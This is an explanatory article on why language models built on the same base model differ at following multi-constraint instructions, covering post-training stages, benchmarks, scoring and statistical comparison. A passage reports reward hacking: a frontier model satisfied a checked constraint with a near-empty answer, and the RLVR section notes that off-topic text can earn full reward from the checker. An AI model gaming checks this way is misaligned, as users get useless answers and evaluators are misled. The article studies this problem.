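# Why models built on the same base model differ in following complex instructions

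## Base models, post-training and complex instructions

A complex instruction is a request to a language model that carries several requirements at once. A user might paste in the minutes of a council meeting and ask for a summary in fewer than 80 words, in three bullet points, naming both Maria Okafor and Tom Reyes, and without commas. Language models that grew out of the same pretrained network can differ a good deal in how often they manage this. One of them might answer:

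- Maria Okafor asked the council to open the Elm Street library on Sundays.
- Tom Reyes replied that the budget covers only six days a week.
- The council put off its vote until March.

Another might answer:

- Maria Okafor asked the council to open the Elm Street library on Sundays, when most families visit.
- Tom Reyes replied that the budget covers only six days a week and that staff costs rose last year.
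- The council put off its vote until March and asked for new figures.

The longer answer is the more informative summary and meets three of the four requirements. It stays under 80 words, has three bullets and names both people, but it contains a comma.

Researchers call each such requirement a constraint, which an answer either meets or fails. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) defines this formally. An instruction $x$ contains a set of constraints $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and a verification function $V(y, c_i)$ returns 1 if the answer $y$ satisfies $c_i$ and 0 otherwise. The task is to produce a likely answer for which every value is 1. For the longer summary, the values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

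A short program can compute all four of these values. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as word limits, bullet counts, required keywords and a ban on commas, and uses them to build the benchmark IFEval. A request for "a funny tone" is also a constraint, but people disagree about when an answer meets it, so a person or another model has to judge. *Can Large Language Models Understand Real-World Complex Instructions?* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) counts an instruction as complex if it sets several tasks or restrictions, but also if the input is long, noisy, mixed in format or spread over several turns of conversation. The council request would become harder in this sense if the minutes ran to thirty pages, or if the user had banned commas three messages earlier.

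Meeting several constraints together is much harder than meeting one. A model that met each of four constraints nine times in ten, with independent failures, would meet all four only about two times in three ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three constraints checked by a program. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The tasks were all solvable, since the benchmark included only those for which GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had produced at least one fully correct answer in eight attempts. For most models, the success rate with three constraints was about a third of the rate with one. Conversation length, which ranged from four to ten user turns, made no detectable difference. Larger models did only modestly better. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the pass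 rate rose from 14.8% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 27 billion.

### Base models

A language model starts out as a base model, a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. This stage is called pretraining. The base model gives every possible next token a probability. To generate text, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

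This procedure treats an instruction like any other text. On a web page, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might appear in a list of similar exercises, so more exercises would be a reasonable prediction of what comes next. Fortune (2022) used this request to illustrate the problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, which might well respond with similar phrases. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, call base models "text-completion" models for this reason, and attribute their unreliability with instructions to a mismatch between predicting text and doing what a user asks.

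A base model that fails to follow an instruction may still have the underlying ability. Researchers often elicit it by placing worked examples before the question, so that a correct answer becomes the natural continuation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used this method because base models still do not reliably follow instructions without examples. One test asked for a list of 20 draws from a stated probability distribution and measured the list's distance from that distribution on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). After a single worked example made the format clear, the base model's lists came within 0.10 of the target on three of five tasks and within 0.20 on all five. Its instruction-tuned counterpart, which needed no example, came within 0.10 on all five.

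### Post-training

Post-training is everything that developers do to a model's weights after pretraining. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) publicly documents the recipe for the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name. Its stages are instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order. Other developers leave stages out, repeat them or combine them differently.

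Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, rewards the model for giving high probability to the answer that someone else wrote. The training data are pairs of an instruction and a reference answer. In the notation of Chatterjee and colleagues, slightly simplified, the quantity to be made small is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log P\left(r_{i,j} \mid p_i, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1}\right)$$

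where $p_i$ is the $i$-th instruction, $r_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of its reference answer, and $N$ is the number of answer tokens in the whole dataset. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01. This is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, except that only the tokens of the answer count.

The formula has no term for constraints. If every reference answer to a "no commas" instruction is free of commas, the model can learn to connect the instruction with leaving them out. If a writer carelessly leaves a comma in, training makes that comma more likely. The comma is one of about fifty tokens and has the same weight as any other, although it decides whether the answer passes.

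Developers can also change how much each token counts in training. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weights on the instruction's tokens and the answer's tokens, training 525 models from five base models and three datasets. The usual setting, with weight 0 on the instruction and 1 on the answer, was never the best on average across five benchmarks. The best setting beat it by about 6.6% on average, though by less than 1% in some cases and by 20% in another. The average somewhat overstates the advantage, because it compares one standard setting with the best of 35 candidates, chosen on the same benchmarks. The best weights for IFEval averaged 0.48 on the instruction and 0.43 on the answer, the heaviest emphasis on the instruction for any of the benchmarks. In many cases, training on the instructions alone improved on the base model.

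Training software can also get the division by $N$ wrong. The Tülu 3 team noticed that models trained with its own software scored differently from models trained elsewhere, and traced the gap largely to how common software averaged the loss. Suppose a batch has one answer of 10 tokens and another of 490. If the software divides the total loss by 500, every token counts equally. If it averages the loss within each answer and then averages the two results, a token in the short answer counts 49 times as much as one in the long answer. Two teams could therefore train the same base model on the same dataset with different objectives and not know it.

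Preference training teaches a model to produce the kind of answers a judge prefers. The judge, a person or another model, compares answers to the same instruction. Developers either fit a reward model to these judgments and train against it (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or train directly on the preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Constraints affect this training only as far as the judge notices and cares about them. A judge who reads the two council summaries quickly may well choose the longer one for its detail, and training would then push the model toward the answer that breaks a rule. If the judge had the list of constraints at hand, training would instead favor the summary that follows them.

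Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, rewards the model only when a program confirms that its answer is correct. In an example from *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a model with 32 billion parameters, a user asks for tips on managing stress during a pandemic, in at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. IFEval's checking program returns true or false for each constraint, and the reward is 1 if all are true and 0 otherwise. The council summary with the comma would therefore earn 0, the same as an answer that broke all four constraints. The checks cover only what the program can measure, so three short bullets about the weather would earn the full reward if they included the two names and no commas.

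### What same-base models share

Same-base models are models whose post-training started from the same base checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights. They normally use the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and they inherit whatever the base model learned in pretraining. The finished weights of two such models are $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_A$ and $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_B$, where $\tau$ is the total change that post-training made. Their weights therefore differ only by $\tau_A - \tau_B$.

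Post-training leaves much of the base model intact. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared the internals of base and post-trained models and found that post-training did not change where the model stores factual knowledge, though it adapted the stored representations and added new ones. The internal direction that separates true from false statements also stayed much the same, but the direction linked to refusing a request changed. The similarities fit the view in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that post-training mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already has. OpenAI reasoned that its post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new.

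Although post-training is a small part of training, it can matter more than model size. The first clear sign of this was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human-written answers and human rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that human raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and that InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3.

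These differences persist between models that have all been post-trained. Lambert and colleagues ran IFEval on models that three organizations built from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models: Meta's own Instruct models, Tülu 3, and Hermes 3 from Nous Research. The scores are the percentage of prompts for which the model's answer met every constraint, with some tolerance for stray formatting.

| Llama 3.1 base | Meta Instruct | Tülu 3 | Hermes 3 |
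|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 80.6 | 82.4 | not listed |
| 70 billion | 88.0 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| 405 billion | 88.4 | 86.0 | 81.9 |

At 70 billion parameters, Meta's model leads Hermes 3 by 12 points. It also leads Tülu 3 at that size, but Tülu 3 is ahead at 8 billion. The same comparison included Nvidia's Nemotron, which isn't directly comparable with the others because its training started from Meta's finished 70-billion Instruct model. The extra training raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges which of two answers is better, from 33.4% to 66.1%, but lowered its IFEval score from 88.0 to 79.9. The same round of training can evidently make a model's answers more appealing to a judge and worse at meeting constraints.

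Many differences in post-training could produce such gaps. Developers choose different instructions, and different people or models write the reference answers. The Tülu 3 team, for example, had GPT-4o write answers where none existed or where a weaker model had written them. Developers may also use different objectives at each stage, train for different lengths of time, or use different chat templates, the fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Some of these choices look trivial but still affect scores. In an early version of the Tülu 3 setup, average benchmark scores ranged from 51.6 to 53.0 across five chat templates. Repeating the instruction tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, which change little more than chance details such as the order of the data, gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6. A two-point gap between two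 models may therefore be due to chance alone.

Comparing finished products cannot show which of these differences matter, because the products differ in most of them at once and few developers publish their full recipes. A better test is to retrain the same base model with one thing changed. Tülu 3 reports such a test on an 8-billion-parameter model. Leaving out the "persona" data, synthetic examples written to teach mathematics, programming and precise instruction following, lowered the model's IFEval score after instruction tuning from 72.8 to 53.6. The persona data made up about 30% of the prompts, so the drop could have come from training on less data. But leaving out the mathematics data, which had even more prompts, lowered the score only to 70.6. The kind of data therefore explains the drop far better than the amount.

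## How instruction-following is measured and compared

Leaving out the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19 points, a drop too large to be measurement noise. Many gaps between models built on the same base are smaller, and whether they reflect a real difference depends on how the benchmark checks answers and combines the checks into a score. Benchmarks check answers with a program that tests each constraint, a model that works through a checklist, or a model that gives one verdict on the whole answer.

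### Checking with a program

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple requests such as "write an essay". Random constraints can clash (for example, five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words), so the team used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. The model then reworded the rest, and the team checked and edited them by hand. The benchmark has 541 prompts.

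*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which follows the same plan as IFEval but with 58 new constraints. Its 300 prompts build on requests from real, previously unpublished chatbot conversations. Many of the constraints are deliberately awkward. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and others involve counting words or copying parts of the prompt.

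Exact matching can fail an answer that a person would accept. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. Strict scoring applies the verification function $V$ to the answer $y$ as it stands. Loose scoring also applies it to edited versions of the answer, and passes the constraint $c$ if any version passes:

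$$V_{\text{loose}}(y, c) = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 8} V(T_t(y), c)$$

The eight versions $T_t(y)$ cover every combination of keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. If the user has banned commas, an answer that opens with "Sure, here it is:" can still pass once the first line is removed.

Loose scoring can also pass an answer that breaks a rule. The longer of the two council summaries has only one comma, in the first bullet, so it meets the no-comma constraint when that line is removed. The unedited version meets the other three constraints, with three bullets, both names and fewer than 80 words. The summary passes because each constraint is met by at least one version, even though no single version meets all four.

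The next step is to average the results. For $N$ prompts, where prompt $i$ has $m_i$ constraints, prompt-level and constraint-level accuracy are

$$A_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} V(y_i, c_{i,j}) \qquad\qquad A_{\text{constraint}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j V(y_i, c_{i,j})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The product is 1 only if the answer meets every constraint in the prompt. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, call the prompt-level measure hard accuracy. They pair it with soft accuracy, which works out the share of constraints met in each prompt and then averages over prompts:

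$$A_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} V(y_i, c_{i,j})$$

Suppose a benchmark has two prompts. A model meets three of the four constraints in the council request and the single constraint in the other prompt. Its prompt-level accuracy is 1/2 = 0.5, its constraint-level accuracy is 4/5 = 0.8, and its soft accuracy is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875.

An "IFEval score" can refer to any of several measures. In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level under strict scoring and 85.4% at the constraint level under loose scoring. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses the average of all four combinations of level and scoring method, which for GPT-4 would be 81.3%.

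Even frontier models sometimes pass these checks with answers of little use. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three model judges rate, from 1 to 10, how well frontier models' IFBench answers dealt with the underlying request. Given one request without constraints, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the answer also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check but was rated 2.00, even though the constraint left room for an explanation. Ratings fell for every model when the prompts included constraints, and fell most for the models with the highest constraint scores. Some loss is unavoidable because certain constraints leave little room for a good answer, such as Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe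 that may not use any word twice.

A pass also doesn't prove that the constraint had any effect. A model that always writes short answers will stay under most word limits, even when the prompt doesn't mention them. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, separates out the rules that go against models' usual behavior. All 12 models scored lower on these rules than they did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Post-training changes habits such as answer length, so one model could outscore another built on the same base on word limits just because it writes shorter answers.

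Most program-checked benchmarks center on English, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), and their rules don't automatically work in other languages. Chinese, for example, has no spaces between words, so words have to be counted differently, and it has no capital letters, so a rule about lowercase doesn't apply.

### Checking with a model and a checklist

For constraints that no simple program can check, such as making a summary suitable for retired residents, benchmark designers break the request into yes-or-no questions and have a language model answer them. InFoBench does this for 500 instructions. FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction one level at a time, up to five levels, so it also shows the level at which a model begins to fail.

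*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent benchmark of 1,645 expert-written conversations, each with a checklist of up to 20 criteria for the final answer. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The best model, GPT-5, passed 86.9% of single requests with many constraints, 73.9% of conversations in which instructions carried over from earlier turns, and 72.8% of conversations with a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The experts kept only prompts that a model had failed during the writing, so the benchmark may be harder for that model and related models than for others.

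Checklists can also include constraints that require some understanding of the task. Surge AI, which sells evaluation and training data and supplied the AdvancedIF prompts, gives the example of a work schedule in which nobody with a religious dietary restriction may prepare pork. The model has to work out which employees the rule covers. Surge AI contrasts this with rules like "no commas", which it argues a model can learn as reflexes. Its benchmark, ComplexConstraints, has 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt.

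With this method, the score depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues had three judge models score the same answers, and a model's share of fully passed tasks differed by 7.1 points on average between judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so comparing two models is fairly reliable as long as the same judge scores both.

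Single verdicts are much noisier than one would expect from the stable rankings. Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of criteria, but each judge passes about 90% of criteria, and two judges who did so at random would agree 82% of the time. Small disagreements also add up over a checklist. If two judges disagree on 5% of criteria, and each disagreement is independent of the others, they will disagree at least once on about 30% of seven-item checklists ($1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30$). To reduce this noise, Surge AI has the person who wrote each criterion grade an answer by hand and confirm that the judge agrees. The same person then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and confirms that the judge's verdict flips too.

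### Judging the whole answer

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench rely on a model judge's overall assessment. The judge chooses between two answers in AlpacaEval and usually rates a single answer in MT-Bench. This assessment covers usefulness, which a constraint check ignores, but the judge may miss a broken constraint, as in preference training. Xu and colleagues review earlier studies which found that judge models also tend to prefer longer answers, the first of two answers, and their own writing. The preference for longer answers is a particular problem when measuring instruction-following, because it penalizes models that keep to a word limit.

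A high AlpacaEval score is poor evidence that a model follows complex instructions, because preference scores can rise while constraint scores fall. This happened when Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 further. Pyatkin and colleagues saw the opposite when they used reinforcement learning on checked constraints, with IFEval rising from 81.1 to 92.2 and AlpacaEval 2 falling from 33.5 to 21.3.

### How small differences compound

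Prompt-level accuracy spreads models apart as the number of constraints grows. Suppose model A meets each constraint with probability 0.95 and model B with probability 0.85, and that failures are independent. Their chances of meeting all $n$ constraints are $0.95^n$ and $0.85^n$:

| Constraints | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 18 |
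| 3 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40 |

A modest difference per constraint becomes a wide gap on five constraints, although nothing about the models has changed.

The calculation assumes that extra constraints do not make each one harder to meet, and that failures on the same prompt are unrelated. MathIF, a benchmark built by Fu and colleagues, can be used to test both assumptions. It has 420 mathematics problems with program-checked constraints, divided equally among prompts with one, two and three constraints. Soft accuracy stayed level or rose as the number of constraints grew, which supports the first assumption. Soft accuracy does not test the second, because it is the same whether the failures are concentrated in a few prompts or spread over many.

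Hard accuracy does depend on bunching. The best model on MathIF, Qwen3-14B, had a soft accuracy of 67.1%. If it met every constraint independently at that rate, its hard accuracy would be

$$\frac{0.671 + 0.671^2 + 0.671^3}{3} \approx 0.47$$

The result would be 67% if failures were bunched as tightly as possible, 34% if they were spread as widely as possible, and 47% if they were independent. The actual figure was 50.7%. Failures may have bunched a little, but the difference from 47% is not much more than the sampling error, so independence is a fair approximation here.

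The independence formula fits ComplexIF less well. The average model met every constraint on 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the rate at which it met individual constraints stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. Even at 40.1%, independence would predict only 16% for two constraints and 6% for three. Part of the difference comes from averaging over models of unequal strength, since the strongest models account for most of the cases where several constraints were all met. The filter that kept only solvable tasks probably also removed many combinations of constraints that interfere with each other. So the formula can overstate how much failures compound as constraints are added, and on real prompts the gap between models A and B might well be narrower than 33 points.

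### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only a sample of the instructions that people might give, so its scores have a margin of error. For a score $p$ on $N$ prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. A score of 80% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{541}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 points. For a score of 30% on IFBench's 300 prompts it is 2.6 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so these scores are uncertain by about 3.4 and 5.2 points.

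Two models normally answer the same prompts, and a paired test makes use of this. Suppose that models A and B have these results on IFEval:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 373 | 60 |
| A fails | 30 | 78 |

Model A scores 80.0% and model B 74.5%. On 451 prompts the two models had the same result, which is no help in deciding which is better. If they were equally good, the other 90 prompts should split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. The actual split is 60 to 30, and McNemar's test measures how far this is from even:

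$$z = \frac{60 - 30}{\sqrt{60 + 30}} \approx 3.2$$

Chance would produce a split at least this uneven in about two of every thousand comparisons. A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of prompts would give $z \approx 2.2$ and a probability of about 3%, much weaker evidence from the same answers.

Both formulas treat each prompt as independent, which can make a benchmark look more precise than it is. *Harness-IF* collected 3,342 verdicts per model, but all came from the same 60 tasks. When it grouped the verdicts by task, it could no longer separate any two neighboring models in the ranking. IFBench has about five prompts for each of its 58 constraint types, so learning a single type can raise a model's score on several prompts.

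A statistically significant difference between two finished models does not show that one training recipe is better than the other. Changing only the random seed moved Tülu 3's average benchmark score by more than two points. A developer would have to train each model several times with different seeds to attribute the difference to the recipe.

### Overfitting to the benchmark

A model can also do well on a benchmark because its training covered the same ground. IFEval's 25 constraint types are public, and developers use them to write training data. Pyatkin and colleagues point to the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which describes combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. They designed IFBench to test whether the resulting skill extends to constraints that the models have not practiced. For small models it mostly does not. Liquid AI, which develops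 the LFM models, reported these scores in *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.2 | 33.5 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 82.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 73.6 | 28.9 |
| InternVL 3.5 4B | 35.4 | 24.5 |

A lower score on IFBench than on IFEval is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, because the IFBench constraints are also harder. The unequal size of the drops is stronger evidence. Qwen3.5-4B leads InternVL 3.5 4B by 51 points on IFEval but by only 9 on IFBench.

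An experiment in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* is better evidence because it follows one model through training. Preference training on data built from 433 IFEval prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 71.2% to 90.7% on the 108 held-out prompts, which use the same types of constraint as the training prompts. The same training raised its IFBench score only from 26.5% to 32.0%.

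In 2025 Pyatkin and colleagues wrote that leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. But in late 2026 the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3%, for Grok 4.3, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies loose scoring at the prompt level, with five attempts at each of 294 prompts. Repeated attempts reduce the error from randomness in a model's answers but not the error from having so few prompts. That second error is about 2.2 points, so the three leaders are effectively tied.

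IFBench's constraints are now public too, and some of the rise in scores may come from training on similar ones. Xu and colleagues used 54 of its 58 constraint types in ComplexIF, a benchmark that adds constraints over the course of a conversation. The seven open-weight models they ran on both benchmarks scored about half as high on ComplexIF as on IFBench.

### What a fair comparison requires

Before crediting a gap between two models to their post-training, a reader should check the following:

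- Both models started from the same base checkpoint. Similar names are not enough. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek's Distill-Qwen-7B under the same base, "Qwen-7B", but DeepSeek started from a different checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.
- Neither model had extra pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further pretraining on mathematical text. When Distill-Qwen-7B scores 61.7 on IFEval and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 73.9, the cause could be the extra pretraining, the post-training or both.
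- Each model gets its own chat template. A model that learned to answer after one set of markers may do worse with another set, and the lower score would then reflect a mistake in the test.
- Decoding settings and length limits are equal. These settings include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Xu and colleagues found that the same Qwen3.5 27B model passed 22.3% of ComplexIF tasks with reasoning off and 37.6% with it on. A tight length limit can cut off a reasoning model before it reaches its answer. Published scores often disagree for reasons that are hard to trace. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a prompt-level loose IFEval score of 73.8 in Ren and colleagues' table and 80.6 in the Tülu 3 comparison. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmark tests, puts a similar mismatch down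 to evaluation settings and notes that testers often do not report their prompt or temperature.
- The prompts and the checking rules are in the same language for both models. If one developer trained mainly on Chinese instructions and the other on English ones, a test in either language favors one of them.
- The developers searched the training data for the test's constraints as well as its prompts. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) reports a search for word sequences shared between its training data and IFEval, which found no overlap. Such a search catches copied prompts. It can miss a training example that bans commas in different words.

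## Llama 2 chat models tested on complex instructions in 2023

In 2023 He and colleagues ran one of the first large comparisons of chat models on complex instructions, testing 34 models on CELLO, a benchmark of 523 samples. Eleven of the models were built on Llama 2, a family of base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters that Meta released that July. Among the Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, the best score was about twice the worst. He and colleagues took this as evidence of a strong link between instruction tuning and the ability to follow complex instructions. But the models differed in much more than their instruction tuning, and the test material was largely in Chinese, a language in which Meta's own chat models often failed to answer.

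### How CELLO scores an answer

He and colleagues collected instructions from six months of their own chatbot's logs and from prompts that experts had written for real applications. They used GPT-3.5 to vary the instructions and make the simple ones harder. The nine tasks are information extraction, planning, specialized expert prompts, writing, brainstorming, keyword extraction, question answering, summarization, and reading structured input such as JSON or SQL. The average instruction is 676 words long, including the supplied text.

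A program scores each answer on whichever of four criteria apply:

- Count limit (108 samples): the number of words, sentences or items.
- Answer format (217 samples): whether a program can parse the answer, for instance as JSON, and how many of the expected marks and labels it contains.
- Task-prescribed phrases (239 samples): words that the task description requires.
- Input-dependent query (414 samples): key phrases that a correct answer would draw from the supplied text.

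Unlike IFEval, CELLO gives partial credit. If the limit is $l$ words and the answer $a$ has $n(a)$ words, the score is

$$f_{\text{word-max}}(a, l) = \begin{cases} 1 & n(a) \le l \\ 1 - \dfrac{n(a) - l}{n(a)} = \dfrac{l}{n(a)} & n(a) > l \end{cases}$$

An answer twice as long as allowed therefore still earns 0.5. For required phrases, the score is the share of a list $K$ that appears in the answer:

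$$f_{\text{keywords}}(a, K) = \frac{N(a, K)}{|K|}$$

where $N(a, K)$ is the number of phrases found. The input-dependent score multiplies this share by $1 - \text{BLEU}(a, t)$, where BLEU measures how many word sequences the answer shares with the supplied text $t$. Without this penalty, a model could collect every key phrase by copying out the whole text.

Suppose a user supplies the council minutes and asks for a summary of at most 80 words that names Maria Okafor and Tom Reyes. A model writes 100 words and names only Okafor. It scores $80/100 = 0.8$ on the word limit and $1/2 = 0.5$ on task-prescribed phrases. Suppose also that the key phrases from the minutes are "Elm Street library", "Sundays", "budget" and "March". If the answer contains three of them and has a BLEU overlap of 0.2, its input-dependent score is $(1 - 0.2) \times 3/4 = 0.6$. Prompt-level accuracy would be 0 because the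 answer breaks both explicit constraints.

The phrase lists also make the score depend on the language of the answer. If the minutes, the request and the key phrases were all in Chinese, a flawless English summary would match few or none of the phrases. It would score close to 0 on two criteria, though it could still score 1 on the word limit.

CELLO's overall score is computed from task averages. The published figures fit an equally weighted average of two means, one over the tasks with complex descriptions and one over the tasks with complex input. The 15 keyword-extraction samples therefore count as much in total as the 108 summarization samples, which makes the overall score noisier than a plain average of all 523 samples. If scores on individual samples had a standard deviation of 0.3, the overall score would have a standard error of about 0.016.

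Researchers still use CELLO as a program-checked test, for example in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025). According to *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), CELLO's main structural weakness is that it doesn't account for how constraints combine. Real instructions can make one step depend on another or set a condition. For example, an instruction might ask for the result if the council voted and the date of the next meeting if it didn't.

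### Results for the Llama 2 models

The table shows the scores alongside the training details that He and colleagues list. They give sample counts in "w", for the Chinese *wan* (ten thousand), so "12w" means 120,000.

| Model | Size | CELLO score | Tuning samples | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlagAlpha | 7B | 0.309 | undisclosed | no |
| Linly | 7B | 0.381 | 1.2 million | no |
| Llama2-chat | 7B | 0.385 | 100,000 | yes |
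| LongChat-V1.5 | 7B | 0.609 | undisclosed | no |
| LinkSoul | 7B | 0.629 | 10 million | no |
| Vicuna-V1.5 | 7B | 0.641 | 120,000 | no |
| Llama2-chat | 13B | 0.402 | 100,000 | yes |
| OpenBuddy | 13B | 0.670 | 1 million | no |
| Vicuna-V1.5 | 13B | 0.699 | 120,000 | no |
| OpenChat-V3.2 | 13B | 0.720 | 6,000 | no |

Meta made the Llama2-chat assistant, and other teams made the other Llama 2 chat models tested. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama2-chat scored 0.393, no better than its smaller versions. GPT-4 scored highest of the 34 models tested, at 0.822.

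The number of samples does not determine how the models rank. LinkSoul used about 80 times as many samples as Vicuna and scored 0.012 lower, a difference within the noise. Linly used ten times as many as Vicuna and scored far lower. At 13 billion parameters, the model with the fewest listed samples scored highest.

However, some of the listed numbers are wrong. OpenChat's developers report about 80,000 conversations for V3.2. The figure of 6,000 matches their first model, which they built on the original LLaMA. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) gives 27,540 purpose-written examples for Llama2-chat, on top of the public instruction data used to start fine-tuning. With these corrections, the ranking still does not follow sample count, but the winner no longer has only 6,000 samples.

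Developers may also define a "sample" differently. OpenChat counts whole conversations, which can contain many instructions and answers, while another developer might count each instruction separately. Sample counts from different developers are therefore a poor measure of how much training a model received. Experiments that vary the amount of data for a single base model avoid this problem.

### Differences in what came before the tuning

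He et al. partly controlled for the starting point by choosing, as their main example, three models with the same base model, size, vocabulary and maximum input length. Llama2-chat scored 0.385, LinkSoul 0.629 and FlagAlpha 0.309.

According to *Llama2中文社区*, the model's public description, FlagAlpha's developers started from the finished 7-billion-parameter Llama2-chat rather than the base model, and trained it on Chinese instructions. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. FlagAlpha therefore inherited Meta's RLHF, although the CELLO paper lists it as having had no RLHF.

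FlagAlpha is Llama2-chat with one additional round of Chinese tuning, so comparing the two helps show what that tuning changed. FlagAlpha's overall score was 0.076 lower, but it scored higher on question answering (0.423 against 0.135) and summarization (0.297 against 0.060). It scored much lower on structured input (0.354 against 0.708) and planning (0.095 against 0.326). The tuning apparently helped the model with Chinese text and damaged other skills.

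Linly's developers changed the model more deeply. Shenzhen University's *The Linly project has released a Chinese LLaMA2 model* (2023) describes adding 8,076 Chinese characters and punctuation marks to the vocabulary. The team then trained the model on 5 billion tokens, including encyclopedias, news, translated text and instruction data. This combined pretraining and instruction tuning in one stage, so their effects on Linly's result cannot be separated. OpenBuddy did well, and He and colleagues list an expanded vocabulary for it too, so the added characters alone cannot explain Linly's low score.

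LinkSoul's model kept Llama 2's original vocabulary. He et al. place it among the models with continued Chinese pretraining, while LinkSoul's *Chinese Llama 2 7B* describes 10 million Chinese and English instruction samples. With that many samples, instruction tuning is less distinct from continued pretraining, because the model can also learn a good deal of Chinese from them.

### The language of the answers

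Llama 2's pretraining data was 89.70% English and only 0.13% Chinese, according to Meta's figures, reproduced in *MEXA* (2024). Yet Vicuna, which had no special Chinese pretraining, scored 0.739 on CELLO's question answering at 7 billion parameters, while Llama2-chat scored 0.135. The base model evidently had enough Chinese for the task, so the gap must have arisen after pretraining. But it may not reflect a difference in following complex instructions.

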